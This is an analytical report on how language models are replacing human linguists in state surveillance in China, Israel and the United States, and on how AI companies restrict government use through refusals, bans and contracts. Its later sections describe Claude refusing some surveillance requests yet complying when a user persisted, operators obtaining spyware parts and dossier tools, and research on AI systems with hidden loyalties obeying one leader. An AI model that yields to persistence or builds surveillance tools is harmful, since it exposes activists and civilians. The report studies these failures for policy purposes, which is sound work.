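| | China | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language gap | Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean | Spoken Arabic dialects | Many languages, at the border and in investigations |
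| Built or bought | State laboratories build models | Built its own after OpenAI refused access; also buys commercial models | Mostly bought |
| Strongest evidence of use | Translation and government services; monitoring still planned | Arabic calls in Hebrew for West Bank commanders | Summaries and translations of tips to ICE |
| Linguists | Censorship firms still hire them | Army is training more | Cuts proposed at the main military language school |

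States seem to build their own models mainly where companies have neglected the language. No company had a commercial reason to make a good Tibetan model, and none had the recordings to make a good model for Palestinian phone calls. ICE mostly needs languages that commercial systems already handle fairly well, so buying is cheaper. Secrecy is another reason to build. Goshen pointed out that a security agency can't use a service like ChatGPT and needs a system cut off from other networks. Open-weight models now meet that need without anyone training a model from scratch.

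Of the three, only the United States shows signs of cutting back on language training. In 2025 a Marine Corps programme announced possible reforms to the Defense Language Institute, the military's main language school, including "significant" budget cuts, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Budget pressure, rather than faith in AI, could explain this. The military has also wasted the skills of some linguists it trained. An Army Arabic linguist who served in Iraq recalled a team in which half the members had learned Korean and the linguists did almost any work except language work.

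Some Chinese reviewers who know the languages now train the filters they work alongside, and some Israeli dialect specialists correct the chatbot. A few such people can improve a system that then handles millions of messages. For Palestinian calls, the number of linguists no longer seems to limit how many people a commander can read about, but the Israeli army was still teaching the dialect needed for Yemeni calls.

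## Surveillance labour and the concentration of power

Several writers regard the labour that surveillance takes as a safeguard against abuse. Watching many people used to require many employees, such as linguists to listen to intercepted calls, and the cost of their salaries meant a government could watch only those it cared about most. These employees also knew whom the state was watching, and could refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or do the work badly on purpose. Software costs little and does none of these things unless somebody designs it to. A few people at the top of a government could therefore watch many more citizens, and would need fewer others to agree.

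### The cost of following a car

The argument that cost limits surveillance is older than language models. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team.

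*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) compares the cost of two ways to track a car, using an estimate of $50 an hour for an FBI agent. Following a car through a city without the driver noticing takes five cars, one for each direction the driver might turn and one to move ahead. With fuel, that costs $275 an hour, or $184,800 for 28 days. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to attach and an hour to remove, and the tracking service charges $40 a month, so the total for the same period is $240.

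Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for courts. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, the police should have to respect the constitutional limits on searches when they use it. The rule fits the Supreme Court's earlier decisions on radio beepers, which were more lenient than its decision on GPS. Two agents in a car still had to follow the beeper's signal, at about $105 an hour, so tailing a suspect with five cars cost only about two and a half times as much as using a beeper. They conceded that the tenfold line was somewhat arbitrary.

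Their figures include the cost of obtaining a location but not of reviewing it. The omission matters little for locations, but most of the cost of monitoring a foreign phone call is paying someone to understand it. The table adds the earlier estimates for linguists, which assume that each linguist costs $100,000 and listens for 1,500 hours a year.

| Task | Older method | Newer method | Times cheaper |
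|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car for 28 days | Five cars, $184,800 | GPS device, $240 | 770 |
| Following a car for 28 days | Radio beeper and one car, $70,760 | GPS device, $240 | 295 |
| Understanding one hour of speech | Linguist, $67 | Transcription, then an LLM, $0.28 | about 240 |
| Understanding one hour of speech | Linguist, $67 | Direct translation from audio, $0.03 | about 2,350 |

By this measure, replacing linguists with software is as large a change as replacing five cars with a GPS device. But the comparison overstates the software's ability, because a GPS device locates a car about as well as five drivers do, whereas software still garbles Lebanese or Emirati Arabic in ways that a linguist would not. Bankston and Soltani also limited their rule to location tracking, though they hoped that courts would find it useful for other techniques.

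### Employees whose consent a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most general version of the argument about consent. They argue that anyone who wanted to seize power has needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. They warn of AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, hidden loyalties that insiders could build into such systems, and a small group having sole access to the most capable ones. Their argument is mostly about soldiers, strategists and hackers, and mostly about the future. Linguists are a useful test because software has already taken over some of their work and some of them refused or leaked information.

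A little arithmetic shows why the number of employees might matter. If *n* people know about an abuse, and each has a chance *p* of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that each employee who knows about a surveillance programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. If employees decide independently, the chance of a leak that year is 63 per cent with 1,000 linguists and 1 per cent with ten engineers. Real employees encourage and frighten one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the chance of a leak would still fall steeply if fewer people knew.

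A single linguist can expose a programme by leaking, but can stop its work by refusing only if nobody else can do it. An agency with hundreds of Arabic speakers can give the work to someone else the same day. The FBI would have lost an eighth of its Pashto listeners if one of them had walked out in April 2004, so scarcity should have given linguists more power over their employers than most intelligence staff have.

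### Linguists who leaked or complained

Katharine Gun was a Mandarin linguist at GCHQ. In January 2003 she and others in her office received an email in which an NSA official asked for help with a surge in spying on members of the UN Security Council, whose support the United States and Britain wanted before invading Iraq. She leaked the email, and the Observer published the story on 2 March. According to Just Security's *Iraq ‘Dirty Tricks’ Tale Gets Star Treatment, But Big Questions Remain*, the leak added to doubts at the UN, and the two governments gave up on a second resolution authorising the war. They invaded that month anyway. Prosecutors charged Gun in November and dropped the case three months later.

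None of the three British inquiries into the decisions that led to the war examined the spying operation, so it is unclear whether the leak ended it. Gun's work as a Mandarin translator also had little to do with the leak. She learned of the plan from an email that anyone else on the mailing list could have leaked. The email named Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria, Guinea and Pakistan, none of which has Mandarin as a main language.

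Reality Winner worked with intercepts as an Air Force linguist in Farsi, Dari and Pashto at Fort Meade in Maryland, where linguists listened to communications in Afghanistan to find targets for drones, according to CBS News' *I am not a traitor*. She began to feel guilty when the news reported high civilian casualties, and she left the Air Force. But in 2017, in a new job at an NSA site in Georgia, she leaked a report on a different subject, Russian attempts to hack local officials who managed voter registration.

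Within hours of the report's publication, a federal commission warned election officials across the country. The Intercept (2018), which had published the report, said its story had been crucial in alerting local officials. A judge sentenced Winner to 63 months in prison. The NSA had found her quickly because its network recorded who had printed the document. Americans learned from her leak something the NSA knew about Russia, but the leak did not restrict whom the NSA could monitor.

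In early 2002 Sibel Edmonds, a contract linguist at the FBI, reported within the bureau nearly a dozen suspicions about a fellow linguist, which together suggested espionage. *A Review of the FBI's Actions in Connection With Allegations Raised* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concluded that documents or other witnesses supported many of her core claims and that the FBI had looked into them only superficially. The FBI ended her contract and could not show that it would have done so if she had kept quiet.

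Edmonds wanted the FBI to do its monitoring better. According to the ACLU's *Sibel Edmonds*, she also reported shoddy translations and a large backlog. Her case is more useful as a test of whether scarcity protected linguists. In February 2002 a manager urged colleagues to settle the matter quickly and fairly to avoid losing "precious linguistic resources". Five weeks later the FBI stopped giving her work. It had used her for six months, after taking more than four years to process her application.

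### The refusals in Unit 8200

In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Israel's Unit 8200 wrote to the prime minister that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. In the letter, reprinted by the Institute for Palestine Studies as *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2014), they objected that surveillance of Israeli citizens is strictly limited but Palestinians have no such protection, whether or not they are involved in violence.

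Levy interviewed six of the signatories in *Intel troops*. One, an Arabic translator identified as N., recalled being told to record any "juicy" detail that could help turn someone into a collaborator, such as debts, illness or sexual orientation. Trainees memorised several Arabic words for "homosexual". Another signatory said reservists had been avoiding duty for some time by giving their commander a different excuse each time, such as an exam or a trip abroad.

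The army dismissed some of the signatories. It said it had called up only a small part of the 43 in recent years, and for only a handful of days, according to Zitun in *IDF dismisses several intel reservists over refusenik letter*. Levy, in *Palestinians hail 8200 protest letter*, reported that a former commander of military intelligence called the signatories a "fringe percentage" of soldiers. According to Brookings' *Israeli Intelligence Veterans Refusal Letter*, the letter broke a taboo but mattered much less to Israeli society than earlier letters from pilots and ground troops. Within about seven years of the letter, the unit was storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud.

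In 2003, an earlier refusal in the same unit led the army to call off an air strike on a building in Gaza that belonged to the Palestinian movement Fatah. A second lieutenant would not pass on intelligence for the strike because he feared that it would kill civilians. According to Levy's intelligence sources, his orders were to report when people were inside, no matter who they were. The army put him on trial and moved him to administrative work. The unit then added a lesson about the incident to all its courses, and instructors used it to lead trainees to conclude that nobody in the unit could receive a manifestly unlawful order.

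### How much the linguists held back

There is no evidence that any of these five acts stopped a state from listening to anyone. The lieutenant's refusal stopped a bombing, and Gun's leak may have lost two governments a UN vote. Edmonds lost her job, Winner went to prison, and others who agreed with the Israeli letter did not sign it because they feared for their careers.

Public cases undercount how often linguists hold back. The reservists' excuses became public only because the reservists later described them to a journalist. Officials may also drop a plan because they expect their staff to object, which leaves no refusal to count. Even so, the shortage of linguists seems to have limited surveillance far more than their moral objections did. The FBI left a quarter of its audio unheard over six years, and no known refusal limited surveillance on that scale.

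The leaks that did most to restrict American surveillance came from Edward Snowden, who worked with computer systems, not languages. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records two years after he exposed it. An agency that replaced its linguists would still employ people like him, though perhaps not many, since a single consultant built Mali's interception platform.

Human listeners could also make surveillance worse. Signatories of the Israeli letter told Levy that soldiers passed around Palestinians' private photographs, and that one department turned off the lights and played a recording of a sex chat at full volume to several dozen people. If software had done the listening, the callers would have avoided that humiliation, but anyone who wanted to use the recording against them could still have obtained it.

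The strongest reason to value linguists as a safeguard is that they know what the target said. N. knew that some of the people she monitored were innocent because she collected the information about them. A commander in the West Bank who reads a machine translation into Hebrew knows less, and the soldier sent to make the arrest may know only a name. The soldier can still refuse, but software has replaced the linguist, who was best placed to give him a reason to.

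### Informers, cameras and trust

Economists and political scientists have measured the effects of surveillance on populations, mostly with data from before language models. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied the Stasi's informers in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, which would bias a simple comparison of places with many and few informers. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. These counties lived under much the same policies, because the central government made the political decisions for all districts, but they had different numbers of informers, because each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance. To reduce the remaining bias, the researchers estimated each county's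 informer density from the average in the rest of its district.

The study found that damage from the surveillance persisted after German reunification in 1990. Where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher (a little over a third of the average), trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower. People there also earned €84 less a month, spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, and took less interest in politics. The effects were larger along borders that cut through a single pre-war province. People on both sides of these borders shared the same older culture, so old regional differences are less likely to explain the effects. The 2021 journal version reached the same conclusions.

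These results apply to language models only by a weak analogy, because a program can read messages without anyone betraying a friend. Informers were friends, neighbours and colleagues, and people had reason to fear that anyone they confided in might report them.

Xu (2023) tested that difference by giving college students in two regions of China different information about how surveillance works. Learning about digital surveillance did less damage to the students' trust in other people and their view of the regime's legitimacy than learning about in-person surveillance, but both deterred them from taking part in politics. If students' survey answers are a guide to how a population behaves, a ruler who replaced informers with software could frighten people just as well and cause less resentment. The heavy damage the Stasi did to society would then be a poor predictor of what automated listening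 would do.

Better information can also change how a government treats everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators do not know who secretly opposes them, so they have reason to keep the whole population content, for instance by paying for public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, dictators can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After counties acquired them, security spending and arrests of activists rose and the provision of public goods fell, which fits the theory.

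The rise in security spending fits poorly with the idea that technology lets rulers rely on fewer people. With better information, the counties found more opponents and spent more on dealing with them. Xu's study covers systems older than LLMs, but it is probably the study most relevant to them, because a program that can read what people write to each other addresses a ruler's ignorance more directly than a camera does.

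*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern for facial recognition. Local governments in China bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Software that reads messages might find people while they are still discussing whether to go to a square, before cameras could identify them there, but the study cannot show that it would reduce unrest as effectively.

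The deterrent effect may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that people in China who know they are under surveillance watch their own behaviour and one another's, and so obey everyday rules without direct coercion. Over time they get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. A government could maintain the effect by punishing people often enough, but it would need staff or automatic penalties to do so.

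*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), a companion study with two survey experiments, proposes that people's reactions depend on how intrusive surveillance is and on whether they are aware that the state means to control them. People can learn this from employees' leaks and refusals, so an agency with fewer employees who know its purposes would be less likely to provoke resistance, even if it watched more people.

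### Police, informers and neighbourhood organisations

A repressive state needs people for more than listening. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's authoritarian control owes less to facial recognition and GPS tracking than to the state's human resources. In an interview with Cheung (2024), he distinguished what he calls preventive repression, in which the state acts before something happens, from cracking down afterwards. In *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen likewise describe a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations.

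Language models would help a government most with preventive repression, because it depends on knowing what people intend. But preventive repression also takes a great deal of work that no model can do, such as visiting a petitioner before she boards the train to the capital or sitting outside her flat during a party congress. One Chinese province still employed 300 operators to run campaigns against critics, although they already used AI to monitor, profile and translate.

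Informers may be easier to replace with AI than police. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) describes an explicitly hypothetical case in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months winning protesters' trust and then join their Signal and Telegram groups. The closest documented case is probably the Chinese-speaking operator who used Claude to approach people in Syria, with no reported recruits. But an agency running a thousand personas would not need all of them to succeed.

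Ball, who covered the Snowden files for the Guardian, recalls that the NSA collected far more than it could analyse. When Congress asked for results, the agency could cite only a donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. He thinks AI has removed that limit, and that whether governments now build pervasive surveillance is "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". This view underrates the remaining problems with false alarms and with languages that have little training data. His point is stronger for protest than for terrorism, because protest organisers are fairly numerous and write in the majority language.

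### Rulers who misread their own systems

Surveillance that frightens people into silence also gives a ruler worse information. People who believe that a machine reads every message will write what is safe, so the population will seem more loyal than it is. The opponents who still speak openly will be the careless ones, who are not necessarily the dangerous ones. This limits the benefit that Xu's theory assigns to surveillance.

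Language models also introduce errors. Their summaries of poor transcripts tend to drop details, so a minister might read a calm and accurate report that omitted the one detail that mattered. Staff have reasons to tell superiors what they want to hear, and software could reduce this problem if its output went directly to senior officials, but an official who wants good news can choose the prompt, threshold and model to get it.

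Employees can at least warn that a question is badly put, though their superiors may not listen. N. told Levy that during the Gaza war that began in 2008, she objected to an air strike on a parade of Palestinian policemen because she thought the strike was immoral and useless against rocket fire. Her officer agreed to pass her objection up the chain of command, but she never received an answer.

A misinformed ruler is less secure, but the people under surveillance gain little from that. The same mistakes put some of them in prison.

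### Cheap translation for everyone else

The people whom states watch, and those who report on states, can also use cheap translation. If a newsroom received a million leaked pages in Chinese, at 1,000 tokens a page, GPT-6 Luna could read them for about $100, while a linguist working at the FBI's planning standard would need 20 years. Exiles can publish in several languages without a translator, and a small country can follow its neighbours' press and officials' speeches even if it could never employ speakers of all their languages.

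This helps independent journalism, but it only partly offsets the argument about power because the two sides have different material to translate. A government can compel a phone company to hand over everybody's calls, while a newspaper has to wait for a leak. Mistakes are also riskier for a newspaper, which may lose a lawsuit if it misidentifies a critic, whereas a government can arrest the wrong person and carry on. The gain is more even for small states, which can intercept communications as well as read them, but they can also use the tools on their own citizens. Cheap translation makes each leak more useful, but it also makes leaks rarer because surveillance agencies need fewer staff.

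### Which governments gain most

Governments gain most from language models where they had few trusted people who knew the language and where they can act on a suspicion without having to prove it. Both conditions hold for an army that controls a foreign population, as in the West Bank, where a commander can act without waiting for a linguist or a judge.

Governments that distrust a minority, as China distrusts the Uyghurs, are in a similar position. If software let them avoid employing members of that minority as translators, those members would lose one of their few ways to soften what the state learns about their neighbours.

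A government that pursues its exiles usually knows their language already, so language models mostly save it hours of reading. Its police cannot arrest anyone abroad, so it has to work through threats, hired agents or relatives at home, all of which need people. A government with plenty of trusted listeners at home, as East Germany had, would mainly save on their salaries.

Automating surveillance saves poor states less on salaries than it saves rich ones. If a listener earns $2,000 a year and works 1,500 hours, an hour of listening costs $1.33, only about five times the price of transcription and an LLM. Such a state lacks people trained to turn scattered records into a file on somebody, or engineers to build the system, and a subscription now supplies some of both. Because models work best in languages with plenty of text, the government could first read in bulk what people write in French,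 English or Arabic, and these are often the educated people in its cities. People who speak only a language with few recordings would keep some protection until someone paid to collect more.

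## Refusals, usage policies and contracts in practice

A government that rents a language model depends on the company that made it, and the company can limit what the government does with the model in four ways. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, ban accounts that break its usage policy, write limits into contracts with government customers, and withdraw service from customers who ignore those limits.

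A model can refuse a request before any harm is done, but it has little information beyond what the user typed. Investigators can study months of an account's activity before banning it, but by then the user may already have what they wanted. Contract terms work only if the customer follows them, which the company often cannot check. Withdrawing service cuts off a whole unit or agency at once, so the company needs good evidence and must be willing to lose the income.

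### Why translation is hard to police

An intelligence officer, a doctor whose patient has handed her a phone, and a cousin who grew up in Canada might each paste the same Persian message into a chatbot and ask for it in English, such as "I'll be at my aunt's at six, bring the papers." All three need the same translation and ask for it in the same way.

A filter meant to stop intelligence officers from translating intercepted messages would mostly block other people's requests. Suppose a company handles ten million translation requests a day, of which 1,000 contain intercepted messages. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 900 requests from officers and about 100,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but intelligence officers are surely a tiny share of the people who use a popular chatbot to translate.

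The volume of requests is a better clue, but a limited one. An officer who translates 20 messages a day could be mistaken for a keen language student. Bulk translation is more conspicuous, but it is now so cheap that the bill may not stand out. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, reading and translating a day of calls from the invented country of 10 million people would cost about $12,000, or $4.4 million a year. A company that analyses customer-service calls could easily spend as much.

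The source of the material can also suggest that a user is conducting surveillance. The operator who approached people in Syria gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, which few private people would have a reason to hold. The user's purpose is the strongest clue, but the company learns it only if the user reveals it, as some did. In its manual, a Chinese state security bureau instructed staff to tell Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

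The rules that Anthropic cites in these cases also depend on purpose. They forbid surveillance and profiling without consent, including scoring activists, journalists and dissidents or compiling dossiers on them. An officer who uses the model only to translate a message and does the rest of the surveillance elsewhere may never type anything that looks like a violation.

Stricter refusals also hinder legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners to lift the restriction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

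### What Claude refused and what it did anyway

Anthropic reported refusals in four of the ten surveillance cases it published in September 2026, but in all four the user still obtained useful work.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What the user obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches to people in Syria | Covert interrogation; fake personas in large numbers | Messages in dialect, live translation, profiles |
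| Chinese "stability maintenance" | A weekly report, at first | Guidance naming ten citizens for "control" |
| Iranian security units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Much of their surveillance software |
| Spyware aimed at people in Iran | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of a working spyware kit |

Refusals worked best when the request itself was plainly abusive. They worked poorly on requests for software, because code that collects names from a web page looks similar whether a market researcher or a security service wants it. They would work poorly on translation for much the same reason.

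The consultant in Mali asked Claude to remove the warrant requirement from a tool that writes intelligence dossiers, and Anthropic does not report that Claude refused. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards were uneven in the three linked Chinese cases. In one, Claude correctly refused at first but complied when the user persisted. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. The company is using these cases to train its models and build new safeguards.

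This evidence doesn't establish a general refusal rate. The nine-in-ten figure comes from one actor's direct requests for malicious software, and Claude was less consistent on the rest of that actor's work. Anthropic does not publish how many surveillance requests Claude received or refused.

Experiments on identifying anonymous writers put a rough upper limit on how often models refuse, although they were designed to measure something else. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested in 2026 correctly identified 67 per cent of 338 forum users, so it cannot have refused in more than a third of cases, though the researchers may have worded their instructions to avoid refusals. In the test by Ko and colleagues, Claude usually named the right person even though the researchers had asked only for a harmless analysis. A model trained to refuse requests to unmask people would have had no reason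 to refuse that request.

### What a ban achieves

A ban does little to stop some users. The developer of the spyware aimed at people in Iran used free accounts, spread over 16 organisations with one member each, and could replace a banned one by opening another. Anthropic's rule on which countries can use its services also failed to keep out the Iranian security units that it later banned.

Anthropic tries to make bans last by tracking how an operator works as well as the name on the account. In two of the linked Chinese cases, the users connected through the same commercial VPN server. The company adds such patterns to its detection software and shares some of them with other companies and the authorities. This should make it harder for the same people to return, at least until they change their habits.

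Publication may help the targets more than the ban does. The operator in the Syrian case had also planned mass complaints and bot campaigns against Uyghur journalists abroad, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*. Even if the operator continues, journalists who know about the plan can warn their readers and explain a sudden flood of complaints to the platforms that host their work.

Bans are most effective against work that depends on daily access. The recruiter in the Syrian case needed Claude for every reply, so losing it would have interrupted his or her conversations. The Malian consultant needed it only to write the software, so the platform kept running after the ban.

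### Microsoft and the calls of millions of Palestinians

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Israel's Unit 8200 still stored millions of Palestinians' calls in the Azure cloud, and Microsoft began to investigate that storage only after the Guardian reported it on 6 August 2025.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a review, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look into the report. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* did not name the unit, but GeekWire identified it as Unit 8200. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not say when the Associated Press asked.

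Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content in such a case, so the investigators never opened the stored files. They relied on Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and emails, which contained evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services. This evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report but could not show what was on the recordings.

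Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft was able to enforce its term against mass surveillance because insiders talked to reporters. A company that bans surveillance and promises never to look at its customers' data will usually need somebody else to tell it when a customer breaks the ban.

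The ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft's final report on the matter, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms the decision and leaves the findings unchanged. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the recordings to a competing cloud, but does not claim that anybody deleted them.

A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer all 11,500 terabytes of the Israeli military's data in about 11 days, and one a tenth as fast would take three and a half months. Finding another supplier and rebuilding the search tools would probably take longer than the copying.

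The withdrawal was also partial, as Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services "including language translation". Other parts of the ministry may therefore use Microsoft's services to translate Arabic, although the company objected to what one unit did with the calls.

Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, and to check periodically as a customer's work changes. Employees can report concerns anonymously through a new internal channel. The company is also re-examining how it handles security clearances in some countries, presumably because employees with a foreign clearance may know things about a customer that they cannot tell their managers. These steps could bring the next case to light sooner, though they depend on employees, as the leak did.

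### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began with a contract and led to two conflicting court rulings. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov's terms as looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

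Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the department's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one, and this monitoring could not block anything. The model's training still shaped its answers, but the two limits were only promises by the customer.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree.

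He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The designation would have implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, even though using the Act would have implied that it was essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

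### The government's case and the company's

The government argued that elected leaders and the laws decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the armed forces' destiny, not "unelected tech executives". The argument has force even for someone who dislikes mass surveillance, because nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and later managers could loosen the company's limits or add others that the public would reject.

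The department also worried that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, according to Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations. He wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and that the company had suggested at a meeting that the department call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty that a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on.

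Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to do only what is lawful would protect people less than it appears to. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

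Both sides agreed that the department could buy a different model. They disagreed about whether refusing a contract term made a company a security risk, and about who should set the limit where the law may lag behind the technology. The second question is harder, and neither court had to settle it. Congress could write a limit into law, which would answer the objection that nobody elected Anthropic. Until it does, any limit beyond existing law has to come from a private company.

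### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue in her case, passed after the Senate raised concerns about globalised supply chains, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. She concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

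The department's conduct weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote "we are very close here". During the spring, officials discussed how agencies could use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats, and news reports said the NSA had begun deploying it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the administration defending the designation in May while still looking for ways to adopt Mythos.

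Lin struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation before her. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose broader definition of supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

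The judges answered the point that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model by saying that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions. Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to keep it from doing national security work.

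Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", that it requires deception. She wrote that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and that any replacement for Anthropic would now face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a security threat.

Her warning matters more for other suppliers than for Anthropic. Under the majority's reading, a limit that a company can neither monitor nor enforce was enough to justify excluding the company. If the ruling stands, a supplier that wants such a limit risks losing its other defence work as well as the contract in question.

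On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

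### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. Its first statement named mass domestic surveillance as one of three red lines, but the contract language published with it let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to its own oversight rules. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo.

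After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause on 2 March that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause covers personal data bought from companies. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the first version mentioned only "private information", which left room for records from data brokers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

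The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a large gap. Tech Policy Press asked how they apply to Americans whose information an agency picks up incidentally in a large dataset gathered for another reason. The Intercept (2026) found OpenAI's public explanations muddled.

OpenAI's clause also ties the limit to existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even where the law permitted the surveillance. That may be why the department accepted OpenAI's clause and rejected Anthropic's. OpenAI's clause still goes further than a promise to obey the law, because it mentions purchased data and excludes the NSA. OpenAI may not have obtained those additions without the public dispute over Anthropic's terms.

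Both companies' limits protect Americans, not the foreigners whom the translator shortage mostly protected. Anthropic's terms expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, so an analyst could have used Claude Gov to translate intercepted Pashto without breaking them. Of the terms in these disputes, only Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance protected civilians of any nationality.

### Open-weight models

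All four tools depend on the company running the model or choosing who receives it, so a state that finds Claude too restrictive can switch to an open-weight model. The tools' effect on that state then depends on how much worse the open-weight model is.

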